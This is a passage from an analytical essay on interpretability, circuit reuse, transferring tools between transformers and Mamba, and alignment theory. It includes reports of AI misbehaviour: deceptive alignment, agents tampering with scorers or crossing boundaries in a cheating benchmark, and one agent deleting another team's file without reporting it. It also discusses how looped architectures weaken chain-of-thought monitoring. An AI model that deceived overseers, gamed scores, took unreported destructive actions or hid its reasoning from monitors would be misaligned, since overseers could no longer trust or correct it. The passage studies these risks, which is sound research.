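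These totals depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Of the 136 pairs, 101 came from the boxes, and only 28 of those worked both ways. All nine pairs for continuing a repeated sequence worked both ways, which fits the idea that models reuse induction heads. Addition had only five pairs, all from one model. Three worked both ways and none failed both ways, so whatever rules that model uses for addition apply to more than one version of the task.

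One-way transfer is also hard to interpret. The circuit for a complicated version may contain everything a simpler version needs, in which case the model does reuse parts, or the two circuits may overlap without either containing the other. Counting shared connections doesn't distinguish these cases, because the median overlap was almost the same for pairs that transferred in one direction (0.55) as for pairs that transferred in both (0.54). As with pictures and text, the number of shared parts is a poor predictor of whether one circuit can perform another's task.

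Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples with similar patterns of importance before looking for circuits. In their experiments, the circuits for different groups worked well on different examples. They treat the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms, to be tested by further intervention. The same procedure could be useful across tasks. If researchers applied it to an unlabeled mixture of tasks and it grouped some word problems with sums written in digits, they would know where to look for a shared mechanism.

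### What single neurons contribute

Finding the same neuron in two circuits is evidence of reuse only if the neuron has the same function in both. Many researchers had come to doubt that neurons have stable functions, because a single neuron often responds to apparently unrelated inputs. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing unrelated concepts in overlapping groups of neurons. If so, two tasks could use the same neuron for unrelated purposes. This was largely why researchers studied sparse autoencoder features instead.

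Several studies from 2026 support a return to neurons as the unit of analysis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as those made of sparse autoencoder features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examined both what makes a neuron respond and what it adds to the model's activity, which is a fixed vector multiplied by the neuron's current activity. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

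One of their examples shows reuse on a small scale. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" when the prompt concerns either John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, or the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's inputs seem unrelated, but its output does the same job for both facts. The two facts need not share anything else, since the model still has to work out from different clues that the answer is John. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of the neurons involved represent concepts related to that fact.

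In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made a broader case against superposition. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, if each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. Another 7 per cent or so have two related functions. Many apparently unrelated responses developed from one another during training. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters.

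The 90 per cent figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says it varies with how much weak activity one counts and what one regards as a single thing. A neuron that responds to similar idioms in two languages could be said to have one function or two. Either way, the two languages would share the neuron, which is why such cases matter to the question of reuse.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), defines a neuron's roles by which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. Most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had either one role or one that mattered far more than the rest. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activity for each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. Short written descriptions of the neurons also predicted, with 95 per cent accuracy, whether a neuron would respond to a given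 passage or to random text.

These results concern separable parts, which a model can have without reusing them. For example, a model could count words with one set of neurons and objects in pictures with another. Every neuron could have a single clear job, and the model would still be close to the "many models" end of the scale. Neurons with narrower jobs might even be reused less. In the image models Cammarata studied, small networks had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds.

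*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit, a 2.9 per cent rise in loss, to 23 language models and found that larger models also need more neurons for each prediction. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An explanation with 286,000 parts for one token is not economical in Kitcher's sense, even if each part is easy to describe. But if the same neurons recur in many predictions, each neuron would need only one description, so how economically the whole model can be explained depends on how often they recur.

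Tigges and colleagues' method could help measure this. Researchers could take neurons that matter for counting both words and objects in pictures, and check whether the same earlier neurons drive them and the same later neurons use their output in both tasks. The model is reusing a piece of circuitry if these connections match, but only a single output if the tasks share just the neuron itself, as may be true of the neuron that adds "John".

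There is already some evidence that adapted versions of a model reuse its parts, the case that worried Hewitt and colleagues. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of several fine-tuned models with the same neuron before fine-tuning, and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had. Other researchers had trained some of these models to have hidden bad behaviours, and the neurons helped an auditor find those behaviours. A description of a neuron in the original model can therefore remain useful after a developer adapts the model, at least for the kinds of fine-tuning they examined.

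## Whether interpretability tools carry over between architectures

The practical case for a common architecture is that a tool built for one model also works on every other model with the same design. For example, a method for reading attention heads works on any transformer but not on a network without attention.

Suppose that researchers want to study N models, which have A different architectures between them. If it costs F to build a set of tools for one architecture, and m to study one model with those tools, the total cost is

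A·F + N·m

With a single architecture, the total work falls to F + N·m, so convergence saves (A − 1)·F and leaves N·m unchanged. In an invented example with four architectures and 20 models, where F is 50 weeks per architecture and m is 10 weeks per model, the total is 200 + 200 = 400 weeks, and a common architecture would save 150 of them. If each model took 100 weeks to study, the same 150 weeks would be only 7 per cent of the total. The value of convergence therefore depends on how F compares with m.

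The sum also assumes that researchers start from scratch with each new architecture. If adapting existing tools takes less work, f, per architecture, convergence saves only (A − 1)·f. State-space models are a good test of how large f is, because they do the same job as transformers in a different way. A transformer keeps a record of every earlier token and retrieves information from it, while a state-space model such as Mamba compresses what it has read into a state of fixed size.

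### The same function computed in two ways

Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, proved that some state-space models and some forms of attention compute exactly the same function. In the models they consider, each new input xₜ updates the state h, and the output yₜ is read from the result:

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ and yₜ = Cₜ · hₜ

The number aₜ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state survives. The vector Bₜ controls how the input enters the state, and Cₜ controls what the output takes from it. Substituting the earlier states into the second equation gives

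yₜ = the sum over s ≤ t of (aₜ × aₜ₋₁ × … × aₛ₊₁) × (Cₜ · Bₛ) × xₛ

This is a form of attention, with Cₜ as the query, Bₛ as the key and xₛ as the value. The product of the a's acts as a mask that gives older inputs less weight. For example, suppose every a is 0.5, B and C are 1, and the inputs are 4, 2 and 1. The state goes from 4 to 0.5 × 4 + 2 = 4 and then to 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3. The attention formula gives the same output in one step: 0.25 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3.

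Updating a state takes work proportional to the length of the text, while comparing every pair of positions takes work proportional to the square of that length. Dao and Gu therefore distinguish the function from the algorithms that compute it. They used the equivalence to bring engineering techniques from transformers to state-space models. The core layer of the resulting architecture, Mamba-2, runs two to eight times faster than Mamba's.

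Dao and Gu say in a footnote that the connection covers only "certain flavors of attention", despite the paper's title. Their proof leaves out softmax, so one token can gain weight without others losing any. It also requires the whole state to fade at a single rate, whereas parts of Mamba's state can fade at different rates. The proof covers only one operation within a layer and excludes the transformer's feed-forward neurons and Mamba's gates.

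Like the proofs that transformers can perform gradient descent, the equivalence doesn't show which weights training will produce, so researchers have to compare trained models.

### Matching features in Pythia and Mamba

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with a 130-million-parameter Mamba model. Both were trained on the same text dataset, the Pile, and used the same tokenizer, so architecture was the main difference between them. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the activity after each layer. They could use this method for both models because a sparse autoencoder needs only a record of a model's activity.

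They then ran a million tokens through both models and matched each Pythia feature with the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly. These correlations averaged 0.74. The same comparison between two Pythia models trained from different random starts gave 0.76, and comparing two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model gave 0.81. Most of the shortfall from 1 therefore arises even when the language model doesn't change. Retraining the model lowers the average by another 0.05, and changing its architecture lowers it by only 0.02 more.

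The average difference of 0.02 may be a slight underestimate. Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, so each feature had about 590,000 possible partners in Mamba and about 295,000 in the second Pythia model, and a good match by chance is more likely in a larger pool. The difference also varied a lot between features. Some had a much worse match in Mamba than in the second Pythia model, and others had a better one.

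The closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a digit. Over 30 per cent of Pythia's features had a partner with a correlation above 0.95. Features for more complex themes usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8, often because the paired features responded to the same theme but most strongly to different examples of it. Complex features also matched less well between the two Pythia models, so architecture isn't the main cause. The labels for complex features, which researchers would most like to carry over, are therefore the least reliable.

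Mamba has no exact counterpart to a transformer's individual neurons. Wang and colleagues compared them with the nearest equivalent and found almost no similarity. This is a drawback of the recent return to neurons as the unit of analysis. Neurons may describe one transformer well, but descriptions of them seem much harder to transfer to another architecture than descriptions of sparse autoencoder features.

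### The same circuit, one position later

Wang and colleagues also looked for a counterpart in Mamba to the induction heads of transformers. Suppose a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again. In a transformer, one attention head records at the position of "Curie" that "Marie" came just before it. At the second "Marie", an induction head uses this record to find that position and copies "Curie" from it.

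Mamba can do this too, although it has no attention heads. To find out how, the researchers used path patching, a version of activation patching that changes only what passes along one route through the network. The state in layer 17 had the largest effect. Before that layer updates its state, a short convolution mixes each token with the three before it, which combines "Marie" with "Curie". When "Marie" appears again, the model uses it to retrieve "Curie" from the state.

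The main difference is that Mamba writes the pair into its state at the token *after* "Curie", whereas a transformer stores it at "Curie" itself. Wang and colleagues call this the off-by-one motif. They saw signs of it in a second task too, and they don't know why it develops. A tool that searched for the stored pair at "Curie" would miss it in Mamba. Path patching still worked once they applied it to Mamba's states and convolutions, so in this case they had to learn where to look but didn't need a new method.

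Wang and colleagues say that the two models implement the same algorithm, but they judged this by inspecting the circuits and did not measure their similarity. As with the circuits for text and pictures, an explanation of the steps carries over but a list of the parts does not, because a convolution in Mamba does what an attention head does in a transformer.

### A less favourable comparison

A more recent comparison of Mamba-130M with the transformer GPT-2 Small seems to contradict these results. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports an activation similarity of 0.78 but a functional similarity of 0.23, and concludes that only 5 per cent of features can transfer between the two architectures.

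The first figure is close to Wang and colleagues' 0.74, so the disagreement is about the other two. Both studies could be right, because two models can represent the same things but use them differently, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether their matched features affect the output in the same way.

It is hard to tell whether Mohan and colleagues found this. The three figures appear in a single paragraph of an appendix, with no explanation of how they were calculated or what makes a feature transferable. The paper defines a "universality" score, but that score measures how consistent a quantity is across inputs, not how alike two models are.

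The study also differs from Wang and colleagues' in ways that would lower the number of matches. GPT-2 Small and Mamba did not learn from the same text, so architecture isn't the only difference between them. Wang and colleagues' autoencoders also expanded 768 numbers into 24,576 features, while Mohan and colleagues' compressed them into 230, which they describe as a compact summary rather than a large dictionary of single concepts. With so few units, each has to combine many concepts, and the autoencoders could combine the same concepts differently for each model.

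Some of the paper's other numbers are also questionable. It gives Mamba's average improvement from one intervention as 23.32 per cent and its largest as 17.5 per cent, which can't both be right if they are in the same units. The 5 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence against Wang and colleagues. A better test would be to change matched features by similar amounts in two models trained on the same text, and check whether the outputs change in the same way.

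### What has to be rebuilt

Mohan and colleagues' work is more informative about the tools themselves. They used sparse autoencoders, activation patching and a method that splits a network's weights into simple components. None of these tools depends on attention. They also note that other researchers have used methods developed for transformers to locate stored facts in Mamba and steer its behaviour.

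Tools that read attention patterns needed more adaptation. Mohan and colleagues used a formula for how much each earlier token influences a later one in Mamba, which gives a table like a transformer's attention pattern. Unlike a transformer's attention weights, which add up to 1, Mamba's implicit weights have no fixed total and fade exponentially with distance, so a rule such as "flag any head that puts half its weight on one token" would have to change.

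Other important parts of Mamba have no counterpart in a transformer, so someone who had only studied transformers would have no reason to examine them. One set of parameters controls the size of the model's time step, which determines how strongly a new token updates the state. Mohan and colleagues traced a bottleneck in layer 20 largely to these parameters. Multiplying selected activity in that layer by 2 or 5 improved Mamba's performance, and they report an average gain of 8.27 per cent from applying the procedure to seven state-space models.

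The architectures may also store facts differently. Mohan and colleagues disabled the parts of each model that they had linked to factual knowledge, then measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. Mamba's perplexity rose for all nine types of fact, by 46 to 475 per cent, while GPT-2's fell for seven of them. They suggest that Mamba stores its knowledge in relatively few overlapping places. The method may instead have been better at finding the important parts of Mamba. Either way, a technique for removing facts from one architecture would need to be tested again on the other.

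So f is greater than zero for state-space models but looks much smaller than F. The most general methods needed little change, but researchers had to adapt attention maps and study components such as the time step. A hybrid model, with some attention layers and some state-space layers, would need both sets of tools. Mamba resembles a transformer in that it also processes tokens one after another through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to a running total, so adapting the tools to a design that differed more from a transformer could take much more work.

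Wang and colleagues' results also bear on m, the work needed to study each model. If features match almost as well between Pythia and Mamba as between two Pythia models, a researcher who has labelled the features of one Pythia model would save only a little more work on a second Pythia model than on Mamba. Most of the differences that make each model laborious to study remain even when models share an architecture.

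### How generality affects interpretability

Convergence could even increase m if the architecture that becomes dominant is harder to interpret than those it replaces. Developers choose architectures mostly for performance, and once one is dominant, path dependence makes the alternatives harder to pursue.

In *ML interpretability*, Räz (2024) examines what is lost as models become more general, starting with two kinds that people find easy to understand. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results. If one more square metre adds £2,000 to the predicted price of one house, it adds £2,000 for every house, so seeing how the model behaves in one place shows how it behaves everywhere. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the house is larger than 100 square metres, and predicts the same price for every house with the same answers.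 Its behaviour for large houses shows nothing about its behaviour for small ones, but the whole tree can be drawn on a page.

Räz regards these as two different paradigms of interpretability, because people understand a linear model through its formula and a tree through the way it divides up the inputs. Two more general models keep some of these advantages. A generalised additive model replaces each weight with a curve, so that

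f(X) = α + f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + … + fₙ(Xₙ)

The effect of floor area may now level off for very large houses, but it still doesn't depend on anything else about the house, and one can plot each curve separately.

The other model, multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), allows inputs to interact. It adds up terms such as

0.5 × (area − 100)₊ × (5 − distance)₊

where the small plus sign means that a negative number counts as zero. This term adds value only to houses of over 100 square metres that are less than 5 kilometres from the centre. For these larger houses, an extra square metre adds 2 to the prediction at 1 kilometre, 1 at 3 kilometres and nothing at 6, so nobody can state the effect of floor area without knowing the distance. People can still read the model by grouping the terms according to which inputs they contain, and plotting those that involve only one or two.

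MARS combines the linear and tree paradigms in one procedure, but Räz argues that it does not merge them. The procedure limits complexity by penalising both the number of terms, as in a linear model, and the number of places where it splits an input's range, as in a tree. Someone has to decide how to weigh these two kinds of simplicity against each other, and there is no theoretical reason for any particular choice. MARS is a formal unification, in the sense used for learning methods, because one formula covers both families but people still need two ways of understanding it.

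Räz identifies four things that make a model harder to understand: more inputs, a larger model, more complicated curves relating single inputs to the output, and more complex interactions between inputs. Deep neural networks do badly on all four. But simplicity in one respect can make up for complexity in another. For example, a small decision tree is easy to read even if it involves several interacting inputs. Greater generality therefore doesn't reduce interpretability by a fixed amount.

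This analysis addresses what function a model computes, but mostly not how the model computes it. A network whose overall function is too complicated to grasp might still contain circuits that people can follow one at a time, and mechanistic interpretability depends on this.

### Hardware that favours dense networks

Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, attribute the dominance of hard-to-interpret models to hardware. Graphics processors (GPUs) perform many simple calculations at once and exchange large amounts of data quickly, which suits networks in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next. Decision trees gain less from GPUs. Seet and colleagues argue that trees and other *localised* models, which avoid mixing many inputs together, would be more common with different hardware.

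SHAP, a method for dividing a prediction among the inputs that contributed to it, carries over from single decision trees to systems that combine many trees. Researchers can calculate SHAP values exactly and efficiently for both, because both use the same simple mechanism, in which each step compares one input with a threshold. For deep networks, they have to approximate the values.

Seet and colleagues propose hardware with slower connections between units but more powerful calculations within each one. Training would penalise interactions among many inputs, so a model would use them only when they improved its predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. They present no experiments, and most of the options they survey are far from practical. Analogue electronics already exist but offer little reason to build more localised models. Computing with molecular machines might be efficient and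 easy to simulate, but nobody can yet manufacture them.

Seet and colleagues' best evidence that localised hardware can work is the human brain, which has much slower connections than a GPU. But they admit that nobody would call the brain interpretable in the sense they want. They attribute this to a mismatch between what neurons compute and the functions people use in mathematics. If so, localised hardware would also need units that compute something people can describe. They also concede that companies won't switch for interpretability alone, and suggest that taxes on energy-intensive data centres could help if the new hardware used less power.

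They also claim that mechanistic interpretability techniques do not generalise between types of model. This is too strong for transformers and Mamba, though it may be true of models as different as transformers and decision trees.

### Transformers with most weights set to zero

A readable design can still be a transformer. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

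The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed each part of the model outside it at that part's average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense transformer that predicted code equally well. Disabling only the circuit severely harmed performance, which is good evidence that the model relies on it.

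The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened a string, and another records whether it was single or double. An attention head then uses the first signal to find the mark and the second to copy its type. These components have a total of only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so Gao and colleagues think someone could have found the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

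Understanding a circuit also let researchers predict mistakes. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, a model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and checks whether it passes a threshold. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. As this predicts, the model closed long nested lists with too few brackets. Dense transformers of similar ability made the same mistake, so in this case a finding from a readable model carried over to ordinary ones.

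Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability, partly because current hardware is much less efficient at skipping zeros than at multiplying full tables. Gao and colleagues expect that such models will probably never match the most capable systems, and they had difficulty keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The researchers also spent about a day studying each of three circuits, which they had chosen because they looked simple.

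These results support Seet and colleagues' point about hardware more than the worry that one architecture crowds out the rest. The sparse models are themselves transformers, and they are held back by the amount of computing they need. Making them wider without adding nonzero weights made them both more capable and easier to read, so the trade-off between the two isn't fixed, but nobody has come close to closing a gap of a hundredfold or more.

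A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights instead of circuits. In a dense model, one weight can do different things in many circuits, so it can seldom be explained on its own. The study tested four models: one from Gao and colleagues, a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on short stories, and the dense model Pythia-70m. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in the dense ones.

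Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two together with *bridges*, simple maps that convert the activity at each layer of one model into that of the other. In one test, they gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark, changed the sparse model's record of the mark to "single", and passed the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

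Bridges rely on the two models having corresponding layers, which is easier to arrange when both are transformers. Explaining everything a leading model does would cost too much, so Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow range of important behaviour, such as deception or refusing harmful requests.

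## What a common architecture does for alignment theory

Interpretability tools explain models that already exist. Alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, also requires claims about systems that nobody has built, because developers have to decide whether to train a more capable model before they can examine it. Even after training, tests may not show whether the model is aligned. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) lists deceptive alignment among the field's main problems. A deceptively aligned model could behave well in training while concealing other aims, and its test results would look the same as an honest model's.

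A theory of alignment therefore needs premises that will still be true of the next system. Some theories base their premises on the model's architecture, some on how developers optimise it, and a few only on the fact that it is a capable learner.

### Theories about transformers

Much of the work Naseem surveys concerns parts that only a transformer has. For example, researchers have traced toxic output to particular attention heads and feed-forward layers. Circuit analysis also suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback mostly changes the components that begin a response and set its style, and leaves those for knowledge and reasoning largely alone. If that holds in general, preference training filters what a model does more than it changes what the model has learned, which would be worth knowing before training a stronger one. Because architectures have converged, the next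 model will probably have the same kinds of parts, so the finding can carry over to it.

The case for monitoring a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, also depends on architecture. Information passes through an ordinary transformer's layers once for each token, so a model with 100 layers can carry out only about 100 steps in a row before it has to write something. Longer reasoning must pass through the text, where a monitor can read at least some of it. The text may still be misleading or unclear, but we can predict that the same kind of limit will apply to transformers that nobody has trained yet.

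*Looped* transformers weaken the premise by sending information through some layers several times. If 20 of the 100 layers run three times each, the limit rises to 140 steps. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, described the reaction to reports that OpenAI had built part of its Astra model this way. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that if the reports were true, the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

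How much looping a model does matters more than whether it loops at all. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the depth of computation in Astra and other leading models was no more than twice GPT-4's. In an essay that appeared in Chinese in 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, the AI writer Sebastian Raschka noted that OpenAI had acknowledged a decline in how well people can monitor Astra's reasoning, but he saw no evidence that looping caused it. He attributed the decline to stronger models writing less, because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less.

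*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that points in a similar direction. The better a model predicts text before fine-tuning, the more it can do afterwards without writing out its reasoning, and changes such as looping can increase this ability. The argument from depth can therefore weaken even if the architecture stays the same, because a better model does more in the same number of steps.

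Replacing the transformer altogether would undermine these theories much more, though how much depends on what replaced it. Companies have invested so heavily in transformers that they seem more likely to add new parts, such as state-space layers, than to replace the whole architecture. In such a hybrid, findings about attention heads would remain true but would explain less of what the model does.

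### Theories about optimisation

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good one when people optimise for it. A reward model is such a measure, so optimising strongly for high rewards will also favour outputs that the reward model scores too highly.

Suppose that a language model's responses vary in quality along a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores quality perfectly, except that one response in 1,000 happens to contain a phrase that adds 10 points to its score. If developers generate 10 responses and keep the one with the highest score, the quality of the one they keep averages about 1.5. With 100 responses, this rises to about 2.3. With 1,000, the average reward is higher still, but average quality falls to about 1.4 because at least one response probably contains the phrase and gets chosen whatever its quality.

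Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it, then optimised language models against the imitations. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original, the improvement in the stand-in's score roughly followed

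d(α − βd) when they kept the best of several responses, and

d(α − β log d) when they used reinforcement learning

With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the first formula peaks at d = 2 and returns to zero at d = 4. The values of α and β changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so measurements on small reward models can help forecast how larger ones behave. Such forecasts are close to what alignment theory needs, although in this case a network stood in for human judgement.

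The argument doesn't depend on attention, so it would still apply if the architecture changed, though someone would have to measure α and β again. Convergence still helps, because the leading laboratories all optimise their models against some imperfect score, and a result about that process is relevant to all of them. Even direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model, can overfit a limited set of human comparisons. The argument would stop applying only if developers stopped selecting behaviour by a score. It implies that enough optimisation will exploit a flaw in the score, but it doesn't identify the flaw or show how soon this will happen.

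### Theories about any capable learner

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is meant to hold regardless of a system's design. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) starts from the observation that most details of a physical system have no effect on things far away from it, and that the information that does matter at a distance fits into a short summary. A tank of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, for instance, but someone on the other side of the tank needs little more than its temperature and pressure. Wentworth proposed that people's concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide variety of other learners will arrive at roughly the same ones.

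Wentworth and David Lorell gave the idea a precise form in *Natural Latents* (2025). Let X₁ and X₂ be measurements of two distant parts of a system. A summary is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- X₁ and X₂ are independent of each other once the summary is known.
- Either X₁ or X₂ is enough to work out the summary.

Temperature comes close to meeting both. You can determine it from a large sample from either end of the tank, and once you know it, you learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one sample by examining those in the other.

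If a person's concept H and a machine's concept M both meet the conditions exactly, each translates into the other. By the second condition, we can calculate H from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone. By the first, X₁ and X₂ are independent once M is fixed, so the value of H calculated from X₁ must be independent of the value calculated from X₂. But these are the same value, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it doesn't vary. So H doesn't vary once M is fixed, which means that M determines H. The same argument with the roles reversed shows that H determines M. Wentworth and Lorell also proved versions for conditions that hold only approximately.

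This would be a great help with future systems, because researchers could expect to find some human concepts inside a machine before knowing how it works. But the proof assumes that both learners make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and a system that knows much more than we do won't. The proof also covers only concepts that meet its conditions. Temperature easily does, but nobody has shown that fairness or consent does. Finally, a system can have a concept such as honesty and still not be guided by it.

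Laboratories' convergence on a common architecture does little to help Wentworth's theory, and it makes the evidence harder to interpret. Two transformers may share a concept because of how the world is structured or because of how transformers work, a difficulty that also affects the Platonic representation hypothesis. Agreement between different architectures, such as the matching features in Pythia and Mamba, is stronger evidence, though the best matches there were simple features. A change of paradigm would therefore test Wentworth's theory, even though it would set back theories about transformers.

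### Is it lucky that laboratories build AI in the same way?

The leading laboratories all train deep networks, mostly modified transformers, on much of the same internet text and with the same next-token loss, then sell them as assistants. This is arguably good luck, because safety researchers have one kind of system to study instead of a dozen. The similarity may also reduce the total risk. Suppose each design has a 10 per cent chance of being catastrophically dangerous, and four laboratories each build a system. The chance that at least one system is dangerous is about 34 per cent (1 − 0.9⁴) if the four designs are unrelated, but only 10 per cent if the laboratories all use the same design.

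On this view, a laboratory that departs from the common recipe is the one to worry about, even if it is behind the others, because it adds a risk that the rest have not taken. Secrecy raises a similar concern, since the methods of laboratories that don't publish them can diverge without outsiders noticing.

The calculation applies when a single dangerous system is enough to cause disaster. If people instead need at least one trustworthy system to help contain the others, variety is better. Four copies of one design would all fail one time in ten, while four unrelated designs would all fail only one time in 10,000.

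It also assumes that the danger lies in what the laboratories share. Laboratories with the same architecture and loss can still differ in which behaviour they reward, how carefully they check for cheating, and what else they add in the later stages of training. If those choices decide whether a model is dangerous, the four laboratories' models already pose something closer to four separate risks than one shared risk.

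Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, offers a partial test. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios take place in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, or reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

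OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. But the company alone doesn't explain the range, because Gray Swan recorded only 8.0 per cent for another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon. Knowing only that these were large networks trained to predict text and then to carry out tasks would not have been enough to predict which would rarely cheat and which would cheat in most runs.

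This is good evidence that the broad recipe doesn't determine behaviour, but weaker evidence that architecture makes no difference. The two Google models belong to different generations, and Flash is the company's faster, cheaper line, so they may differ in size and design as well as in training. Outsiders can rarely check. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, architectural details, training data and training methods from its 2023 report, and such secrecy has since become common. Kahn reported in September 2026 that Pachocki had promised more details of Astra's architecture, but only at some later date. The line of models that cheats least may therefore be one of those furthest from the standard transformer. A fair test of architecture would hold the data and rewards fixed and change only the network's layout, which nobody outside the companies can do with models like these.

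The theory about optimisation does somewhat better in the comparison. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, which is the kind of failure Goodhart's law leads us to expect. But the law is compatible with cheating rates of both 0.8 and 62.8 per cent, so a developer can't use it to estimate how much cheating to plan for.

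### When one model checks another

Companies increasingly use language models to grade, label and monitor the work of other language models. This works less well if the models make the same mistakes. How often two models agree is a poor guide to whether they share mistakes, because two models that are each right 95 per cent of the time will agree on 90 per cent of questions even if they never get the same question wrong.

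Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) introduced a measure that allows for this, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. It has the form

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For multiple-choice questions, the observed agreement is the average probability that the two models would pick the same option, given the probabilities they assign. The expected agreement is what independent models with the same accuracies would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. With accuracies a₁ and a₂ and k options, it is

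a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1)

If both models answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly, the expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. An observed agreement of 0.75 then gives a similarity of 0.28. Independent models score 0, and a score of 1 means the models always agree.

They found that models used as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. They also trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, and the stronger models improved more when the two were less alike, presumably because each had learned things the other hadn't. Most worryingly for oversight, more capable models made more similar errors.

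Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked randomly among the three wrong options, they would have agreed about a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more closely correlated errors, but so did large, accurate models that shared neither. Architecture therefore accounts for some of the similarity, but changing it wouldn't remove all of it.

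The questions could explain part of the trend. As models improve, the questions they still get wrong are increasingly those with a misleading option or a mistake in the answer key, and two good models will choose the same misleading option or give the same correct answer that the key marks wrong. This would inflate the correlation even if the models shared no weakness that mattered in use.

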